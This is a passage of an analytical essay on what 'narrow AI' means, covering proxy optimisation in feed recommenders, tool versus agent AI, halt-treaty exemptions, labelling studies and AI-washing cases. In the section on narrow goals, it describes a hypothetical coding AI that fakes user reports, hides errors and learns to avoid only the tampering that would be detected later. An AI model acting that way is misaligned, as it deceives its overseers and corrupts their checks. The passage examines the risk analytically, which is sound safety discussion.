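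The worry about proxies depends more on whether people click on posts that don't satisfy them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared posts selected by Twitter's ranking with posts in chronological order, and asked users about both. The ranking favoured angry posts about political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. We would expect this if engagement were an imperfect proxy that the feed was already optimising too hard, at least for politics.

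These results support Christiano's comparison for polarisation and weaken it for users' satisfaction. But the experiments mostly compared ranking with no ranking, or one kind of ranking with another. To apply Christiano's test directly, researchers would have to vary how well the feed predicts clicks, or how many posts it chooses from, and see whether the side effects grow.

### Tools that search

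An older argument also depended on which programs count as typical. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his complaints, that the institute ignored the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores the possibilities and shows the result, and a person decides what to do. Karnofsky wrote that every application he knew of "seems to work essentially the same way", including Siri, Watson and a chess program.

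This argument generalises from existing software to a future general AI, and the breadth of the sample makes it look stronger than it is. One critic replied that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. The critic cited the algorithm that won Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings, which combined 107 other algorithms and would have been much harder to explain than a route.

Google Maps is also a less clear example of a program without a goal than it seems, because it searches possible routes for the fastest. That makes it an optimiser under the definition that requires internal search. On Karnofsky's account, it is safe because it only displays its answer. "Tool" therefore describes a limit on how the program can act, and the owner can remove that limit by connecting the output to a car's steering.

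*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* doubts that limiting AI to answers and advice would last or be enough. A program that only answers questions might still influence its users to ask easier ones. Others in the 2012 discussion pointed to competition, since a trader with an advisory program will lose to a fully automatic system that acts in milliseconds, although people assisted by software still did well in slower kinds of trading.

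In a later discussion, one commenter defended limited agents by saying that automated trading systems have kill switches and sanity checks. Many do, but SMARS didn't have enough of them. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and that its main tool for monitoring risk depended on people watching a screen. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the program when the account exceeded it. The program traded for 45 minutes, although in theory people could overrule it.

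### Narrow goals and broad abilities

Barak and Edelman proposed a different limit. They separate AI with short-term goals, whose output people can judge at once, such as code or a bridge design, from AI that carries out its own plans over years. They think most of AI's value will come from the short-term kind, because the world is too chaotic for even a very intelligent planner to see far ahead. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be more useful than an AI chief executive. They accept that short-term systems carry other risks, but argue that the design rules out distant aims such as world domination.

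One commenter accepted much of this and recommended focusing on "narrow" systems, meaning systems with limited, short-term goals but not necessarily limited competence. A chess program is narrow in a different sense. A system could know as much as the best engineers about software, servers and human behaviour, and still have only the goal of making today's code pass its tests.

The reply then explained how such a system could acquire longer-term goals by accident:

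1. A company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for results, such as what users report in the first hour.
2. This rewards good code, but also code that hides errors or fakes the reports.
3. The company discovers some of the tampering months later and uses those cases as examples of what not to do.
4. The AI may learn not to tamper. It may instead learn not to tamper in any way that the company would discover later, which means planning months ahead.

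Its author made a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering of this sort would become a significant problem if developers kept using much the same methods. Another commenter objected that faked reports would hurt the company itself, so it would have good reason to fix the cause. A third expected companies to train away the visible symptoms because that is cheaper, and compared the result to the overuse of antibiotics. Whether a company fixes the cause depends largely on who is harmed. Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to find the fault, but a company whose recommender annoys its users may earn more from them.

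None of this could happen to a billing program, however long it ran. To learn whether short-term goals are safe, researchers would have to study capable systems that have them, and the history of ordinary software contains very few such systems.

### Objections to the complaint

Some people think the complaint makes too much of powerful search. DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, argues that very simple statistics can do great harm when somebody aims them at the wrong thing. The post estimates a company's total effect on a person as

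total effect ≈ average strength of the interaction × time spent

Two 15-minute visits to a doctor take half an hour a year, while two hours a day on social media add up to 730 hours. By this formula, the feed could be 1,460 times weaker per hour than the doctor and still have as large an effect. The formula is crude, since it assumes that effects add up and doesn't distinguish good ones from bad, but it explains how a weak program can matter.

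DialecticEel also imagines a piece of writing so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives all their money to the company running the platform. The company wouldn't need a clever algorithm to profit from it. Dagon, a commenter, replied that finding or creating such a piece would take a great deal of complexity, even if showing it didn't. DialecticEel answered that other people have a strong incentive to create it, and that the platform could then use a "multi-armed bandit", a simple method that tries several options, records how well each does and shows the best one more and more often.

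DialecticEel is right that an optimiser needn't be intelligent to do harm. But a bandit algorithm is an optimiser, because it has a score and searches for ways to raise it. Thousands of creators add much more search by looking for whatever the platform rewards. The objection therefore extends the warning to more programs, but not to those that don't search. A telephone company's program can also harm a million customers by overcharging them, but the company can end that harm by correcting the rule.

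Another objection is that all of this is a matter of degree. Christiano allowed that the feed's steering might be a weaker form of the steering he feared. There is also no exact size at which a recommender's pool of posts becomes dangerous. In the bait example, the chance of finding bait rises smoothly from 1% to nearly 100% as the pool grows.

A recommender that chooses from 10 posts might run for months with few complaints, but its record would be a poor guide to one that chooses from 10,000. This is a reason to describe systems by how hard they search, and it makes the loose label "narrow AI" less useful. If we knew how the harm grows with the amount of search, we could learn about strong optimisers from weak ones. We would still learn nothing about this from a billing program, because it does no search.

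Vague words can be useful. People can use the word "bald" without agreeing on an exact number of hairs, and "narrow AI" is clear enough for telling a newspaper reader that a chess program can't drive a car. The complaint about loose definitions doesn't apply to this use.

The main problem is that "narrow AI" groups narrow optimisers with other programs, and a stricter lower limit wouldn't fix this. If everyone agreed to exclude billing programs, the sample would contain fewer irrelevant programs, but the term would still cover both the chess program, which searches when it runs, and the spam filter, which doesn't. To that extent, it is a mistake to blame the loose definition, because a strict one would have the same fault.

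### Exempting narrow AI from a halt

The definition has more direct consequences for proposals to stop the development of general AI while allowing narrow AI to continue. The upper limit of what counts as narrow matters most here. A treaty can safely exempt a billing program as narrow AI, but it may fail completely if it exempts a general system because somebody has called it narrow.

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI trained for a task or family of tasks, and contrasts AI with traditional software, which follows precise instructions. In the 2025 version, he treats danger as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in only one would face light rules, those strong in two would need a case for their safety, and those strong in all three would face the strictest requirements. Aguirre also proposes banning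 any model that takes more than 10²⁷ calculations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ calculations a second.

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and further training of an existing model beyond 10²³. An international body could permit larger runs in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

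Limits on computing are useful because inspectors can apply them without deciding what "narrow" means, but inspectors do have to decide that when they grant exemptions. If they judged a system by the product built on it, a company could train a very large general model, add a filter that accepts only medical questions, and apply for the medical exemption. Anyone who obtained a copy of the model could then remove the filter. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test what the model can do and look at what went into its training.

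A system with narrow goals and broad abilities, like the coding AI in the reply to Barak and Edelman, would also count as narrow if the word referred to goals. Even a system limited to one field could be a problem if that field was AI research, since it might help its owners build the general system that the agreement forbids. MIRI's draft deals with this partly by restricting research as well as training. In Aguirre's scheme, such a system might be strong in autonomy and intelligence but not in generality, so it would need a safety case but wouldn't fall into the strictest category.

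Either proposal would probably have little effect on a feed recommender. It does one job and can run on a model far below both computing limits, so during a halt to general AI it could still search larger pools of posts for ones that people will click.

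## How the label is used, and proposals for using it better

Existing policy documents would give little help to officials deciding which systems a halt exempts. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues collected 40 documents on AI policy and ethics that governments, companies and non-profit groups had published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it.

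### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Krafft and colleagues used a scheme from a standard textbook to sort the definitions they found. A definition may concern how a system thinks or how it behaves, and it may compare the system with people or with an ideal standard, such as logic or success at a set goal. Minsky's definition, about machines doing what takes intelligence in people, falls under human behaviour, while one that mentions analysing the environment and acting to achieve specific goals falls under ideal behaviour.

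Of the definitions in the policy documents, 57% compared AI with people. AI researchers tended to compare it with an ideal standard instead. In a survey of 98 researchers, 18 chose to write a definition, and 13 of those used an ideal standard. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sample is tiny and the two people who classified the answers initially agreed on only 56% of them. But in a second survey, 86 researchers picked the best of four ready-made definitions, and 65% chose one with an ideal standard.

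Krafft and colleagues conclude that policymakers may worry too much about hypothetical humanlike machines and overlook software already in use. This conclusion is only partly convincing. A definition that requires a program to think like a person does exclude most ordinary software, but Minsky's definition covers the telephone company's billing program and even a calculator. A standard of ideal behaviour also excludes little, because Krafft and colleagues describe such behaviour as correctly accomplishing the tasks a system is programmed to accomplish, and the billing program does that.

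Researchers agreed better about examples. The first survey showed them six technologies and asked whether each was based on AI:

| Technology | Researchers who agreed it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares faces with police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
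| Binoculars | 0% |

People were unlikely to disagree about binoculars, so including them in the list makes agreement look somewhat easier than it is. The Roomba is a harder case because some models of the time mapped the room while others mostly bumped into furniture and turned, and researchers may have had different models in mind.

Members of the same team had earlier found that city employees in Seattle didn't regard license plate readers or booking photo software as AI. If a law had required the city to report its "AI systems" without defining the term, those employees could honestly have left out both, though most researchers would have included them.

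### What the label does to people's judgement

In *It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether people judge the same decision-making system differently depending on what it is called.

The term used for a system changed how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Of ten common terms, "artificial intelligence" made the system seem the most complex.

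This makes it hard to compare studies that use different terms. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) gives the example of two studies of software that screens job applicants. One called the software an algorithm and found that people preferred a human manager, while the other called it AI and found that people preferred the AI. The wording may explain the difference, though the studies will also differ in other ways.

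Nobody appears to have repeated Langer and colleagues' experiments exactly. Candrian and Scherer ran the closest follow-up, in which 286 people predicted students' college grades over 12 rounds with advice from a computer system. They told half the participants that the advice came from an "algorithmic" system and half that it came from an "AI" system, but showed both groups identical forecasts. The forecasts were almost perfect for five rounds, then wrong by over 20% in the sixth. After that mistake, average confidence in the system was 67% in the AI group and 57% in the algorithm group.

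A second experiment, with 657 people forecasting the prices of shares or cryptocurrencies, produced a smaller gap of 67% to 63%. The gap remained after adjusting for how much people had trusted the system just before its mistake. Candrian and Scherer report that the gap disappeared for cryptocurrencies, which are harder to predict. That claim is doubtful, because they found no significant difference between the gaps for shares and cryptocurrencies.

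Their explanation is that people expect a system that follows fixed rules to repeat its mistakes, and one that learns to correct them. In the first experiment, participants in the algorithm group did rate the error as more likely to recur, by about 1.1 points on a 7-point scale. This expectation is often wrong about real systems. For example, a spam filter that learned its weights from data will misfile the same message again if nobody retrains it.

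Candrian and Scherer gave each group a description of how its system worked as well as a name, so their results don't isolate the effect of the word "AI". People may have been more forgiving because they had read that the system could learn.

Names can also affect what people do. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, asked 568 people to predict share prices or romantic attraction with advice from a system that went by one of several names. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

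weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses $100, is advised $140 and settles on $110, the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. On both kinds of task, people followed advice more closely when it supposedly came from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". So a company may change how much customers rely on its program just by renaming it.

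### The money in the label

Companies have a financial reason to use the label broadly. Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that companies identified with AI raise 15% to 50% more in each funding round than other technology startups. This doesn't prove that the label attracts the money, because the companies may differ in other ways. Candrian and Scherer also point out that parts of Salesforce's "Einstein AI" software rely on basic regression.

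Exaggerating a product's use of AI is usually called "AI washing", and regulators do act when the claims are false. On 18 March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had settled charges of misleading people about their use of AI. Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that each had told potential clients that AI would help make its investment recommendations, but allegedly neither had developed the AI it promised. Delphia made its claims between 2019 and 2023 in official filings, in a press release and on its website, according to NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Brings Two More “AI Washing” Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers* (2024).

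The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 and then brought three, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026):

- **GenesisAI**, which settled in August, ran a marketplace for AI models. The SEC alleged that it had misled investors about its revenue, value and customers, and that its waiting list of customers didn't exist. Perera (2026), in *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering*, puts the money raised at more than $5.3 million.
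- **Cryptoaiml** advertised "AI-generated trading signals" that were supposedly 98% accurate. The SEC alleged in September that it had no real trading platform and made no trades.
- **TSAI Pro** offered to rent investors AI trading bots with guaranteed profits. According to the SEC's complaint, there were no bots.

Another American regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, started more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI abilities in 2025, according to Mondaq's *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026). Many of its latest cases concern claims companies make to other businesses. The SEC may now be shifting its attention to whether companies are honest about what they spend on AI and what they can expect to earn from it. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) argued that this had become the main question after the SEC's enforcement director spoke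 about AI disclosures in October 2026. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) makes a similar prediction.

The SEC could bring these cases without deciding what counts as AI, because a trading bot that doesn't exist isn't AI under any definition. It would be much harder to punish a company for selling a real billing program as "narrow AI", because the company could point to a published definition that includes it. Enforcement therefore discourages companies from claiming to have AI that doesn't exist, but does little to stop them from applying the term loosely to real software.

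### Saying "automation" instead

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, proposes replacing "AI" with "automation". She says this lets people ask what is being automated, who is automating it and why, who benefits, how well it works for that use, who is harmed, who is accountable, and which existing regulations apply (quoted in Willison, 2023).

An honest answer to Bender's question about existing regulations would have been enough to stop Robodebt, whether or not the program was AI, because averaging people's incomes didn't fit the legislation. Bryson wants a broad legal definition of AI partly so that simple software can't escape scrutiny, but people can use Bender's questions to scrutinise such software without defining AI.

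A related argument is that the word "AI" itself misleads. Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, announced in 2022 that she would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", because the terms might lead the public to think the technology is more capable than it is. Langer and colleagues found that people thought "AI" was more complex than an "automated system", which gives her concern some support, although a system can seem complex without seeming capable.

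*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested the broader idea that humanlike language raises trust by surveying 954 people about fictitious products. Trust appeared to depend more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of humanlike language than on humanlike language alone. Replacing one word may therefore change people's attitudes less than advocates of the change hope.

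The main drawback of Bender's proposal is that "automation" doesn't separate programs that calculate from programs that search. The billing program and the feed recommender both automate something. Bender's question of how well they work reveals the difference only if people choose the right measure. Measured by clicks, a recommender works better when it finds more clickbait, so its owner could answer that it works well.

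The proposal also fits some systems badly. The question "What is being automated?" is easy to answer for the billing program, which replaced clerks. It is harder to answer for the recommender, which doesn't simply take over an old job, because no staff of editors ever arranged a separate feed for each of several million readers. A language model can do so many jobs that the question needs a separate answer for each use. Bender's wording allows for this, since she asks how well the automation works in a particular case.

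### Regulating without defining AI

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett makes a narrower proposal for legislators in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised to discuss the EU's 2021 draft AI Act). Schuett argues that laws shouldn't use the term AI to determine what they cover. A good legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement, flexibility. For example, a definition based on achieving goals includes game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate, and can exclude a self-driving car because it fails to notice pedestrians.

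Schuett would have legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and describe its sources in three ways:

- **Technique**, or how developers make the system. An example is supervised learning, which means learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs.
- **Application**, or what people use the system for, such as recognising faces.
- **Capability**, or what the system can do, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without human involvement.

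Schuett judges that a law based only on techniques or only on capabilities would cover both too much and too little, while one based only on applications would mainly cover too little. The solution is to combine the three criteria, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". A police force can tell fairly easily whether it has such a system, and the rule wouldn't apply to a company that makes chess programs.

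Krafft and colleagues prefer to keep a definition, and they recommend the OECD's from 2019, which covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. They like it because it includes technology already in use, such as licence plate readers. Schuett considers the same definition and objects that many systems within it don't need regulation. Which view is better depends on what a law requires. If a city only has to list its systems, including a few harmless ones adds little work. But if every company has to test and document its systems, a definition this broad could be very expensive.

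Schuett is too confident that techniques are easy to identify. A lender that fits a credit scorecard uses past borrowers as inputs and their defaults or repayments as labels, which fits the definition of supervised learning. Yet Schuett contrasts recruiting software that uses "a simple statistical approach" with software that uses supervised learning, a distinction the definition doesn't make. A law based on that definition would revive the argument about whether logistic regression counts.

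Legislators can avoid that argument by defining a rule's scope by application and capability, without mentioning technique. A rule for "programs that refuse loans without human involvement" covers both the scorecard and X-MATE, the mortgage assessment program with hand-written rules. A lender could escape it only by giving a person a real part in the decision, which may be what the legislators want.

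The main drawback of Schuett's approach is that somebody has to foresee each risk and write a rule for it, and Schuett accepts that new applications will almost certainly appear. Listing applications is even less useful for AGI, which people could use for nearly anything, so Schuett suggests defining dangerous capabilities instead. One is "recursive self-improvement", defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Read literally, that definition might include a spam filter that retrains itself every night on its users' corrections.

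The EU's AI Act follows Schuett's approach only in part. Schuett praised the 2021 draft because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined which systems it regulated, leaving the term "AI" as an "empty shell". The final Act kept a list of uses but dropped the list of techniques. Its coverage therefore depends partly on the definition of AI, in particular the test of whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs.

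### A broad usage and a strict one

Neither Bender nor Schuett offers a better meaning for "narrow AI". People who want to keep the term have two main options. A broad usage covers any program that does work that used to require human judgement, but only in a limited domain. A strict usage also requires the program to have learned from data or to search among possible outputs.

Candrian and Scherer use "AI" more strictly still. They reserve it for self-learning systems and call programs that follow rules written by experts "algorithmic". The three usages give these answers to the question "Is it narrow AI?":

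| Program | Broad usage | Strict usage | Learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing program | Yes, if working out a bill takes judgement | No | No |
| Credit scorecard | Yes | Yes, if fitting weights counts as learning | Yes, if fitting weights counts as learning |
| Airline scheduler | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed recommender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
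| Language model | No, too general | No, too general | No, too general |

The best argument for the broad usage is that people can apply it without seeing any code. Someone refused a loan knows that a loan officer would have used judgement, and doesn't need to know how the bank's program works. A company can't avoid the label by saying that its program only follows rules. But the label then covers most useful software, so people learn very little about a program from it. The usage still leaves the simplest programs in doubt, such as one that multiplies minutes by a tariff, because a clerk doing the same work would use arithmetic but hardly any judgement.

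The strict usage removes that doubt. It excludes the billing program and includes the chess program and the spam filter, which nearly everyone calls narrow AI. A rule that required learning would be simpler, but it would exclude the chess program, which is a serious drawback. The strict usage still has some odd results. It includes the airline scheduler, which people seldom call AI, and excludes X-MATE, which Kingston classes as AI. It may also include a website that sorts flights by price, since the site compares possible outputs by a score.

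A more serious problem is that the strict usage covers any program that learns or searches, so the label doesn't show whether a program learns, searches or does both. Like the broad usage, it therefore fails to separate the spam filter from the recommender.

### Describing the program

The remaining option is to leave the label out and describe the properties that matter. The table below does this for programs in typical use.

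| Program | Who or what set its rules | Does it search in use? | What it pursues in use | How wide its domain is | Does its output take effect without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing program | People | No | Nothing | One company's telephone bills | Yes, it sends the bill |
| Credit scorecard | People chose the form, and data set the weights | No | Nothing | Applications for one type of loan | Yes, if the bank sends refusals automatically |
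| Airline scheduler | People | Yes, among plans | Lowest cost | One airline's schedule, though its solver handles many other problems | Usually not, since planners can change the plan |
| Chess program | People | Yes, among moves | A high-scoring position | Chess | Yes in an online game |
| Spam filter | Data, including labels from people | No | Nothing | Any email, but only one question about it | Yes, it moves mail to the junk folder |
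| Feed recommender | Data set the predictions, and people set the value of each reaction | Yes, among posts | A high predicted reaction score | Posts on one platform | Yes, it orders the feed |
| Language model | Mostly data, including people's preferences between outputs | Unclear, though it can compare options in its text | Usually whatever the user asks for | Many tasks that involve text | Only if someone connects it to other software |

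People who disagree about whether a system is AI can still agree on its row in the table. Whether they call the airline scheduler AI or operations research, they can accept that it searches for the cheapest plan and that planners can change the result. Readers can also choose the columns that suit their purpose. A lawyer applying the EU's definition of AI will start with who set the rules, while one applying the GDPR will start with whether the output takes effect without human involvement. Someone assessing the risk from a narrow optimiser needs the columns on search, goals and effects, where the recommender clearly differs from the spam filter.

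The answer in the last column can differ between two organisations that use the same program. This is inconvenient for a company that wants one description for all its customers, but it is also a reason to include the column, because a scheduler whose plans go straight to the crews needs more checks than one whose plans go to an experienced planner.

Some answers will still be vague or disputed. Here, "Does it search?" means "Does it compare possible outputs by a score?", but a reader who prefers Flint's definition of an optimiser would instead want to know whether the system recovers from disturbances. The width of a domain has no agreed unit. Whether the language model searches remains "unclear", but that answer is more informative than a label that hides the uncertainty.

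The biggest drawback is that the answers take effort to find. An applicant can't inspect a bank's scorecard, and the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret even from researchers. Descriptions are also too long for headlines.

Plain descriptions can also sway readers, since a company could choose true but flattering ones just as it can choose a flattering label. A lender might truthfully advertise that its scorecard draws on the records of 150,000 borrowers, without mentioning how often it is wrong. Still, other people can check whether a specific description is true, which is its advantage.

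### Two sentences rewritten

Suppose an investment adviser's website says:

> Our fund uses narrow AI to choose investments.

Under the broad usage, this could be true of a spreadsheet that picks the companies with the highest dividends. A version that can be checked might be:

> Every Monday, a model fitted to ten years of share prices predicts next month's return for 500 companies. Our program buys shares in the 20 with the highest predicted returns, and no manager reviews the purchases.

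A regulator could ask for the model, the data used to fit it and the record of trades. If there were no model, the adviser's statement would be plainly false, whatever "AI" means. The client also learns that the program searches for high predicted returns, which the original left out. Nothing in the description suggests that the program tries to avoid risk.

The other sentence is typical of arguments about safety:

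> Narrow AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

A supporter can cite feed recommenders and a critic can cite chess programs, and neither has to admit being wrong. A more useful version names the system, the change and the harm:

> If a feed recommender chooses from 10,000 posts instead of 100 and keeps the same scoring formula, a larger share of the posts it shows will be ones its users regret seeing.

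A company could test this by randomly giving some users the larger pool and asking both groups about the posts they saw. The prediction would fail if people mostly click on posts they are glad to have read, because the larger pool would then give them a better feed.
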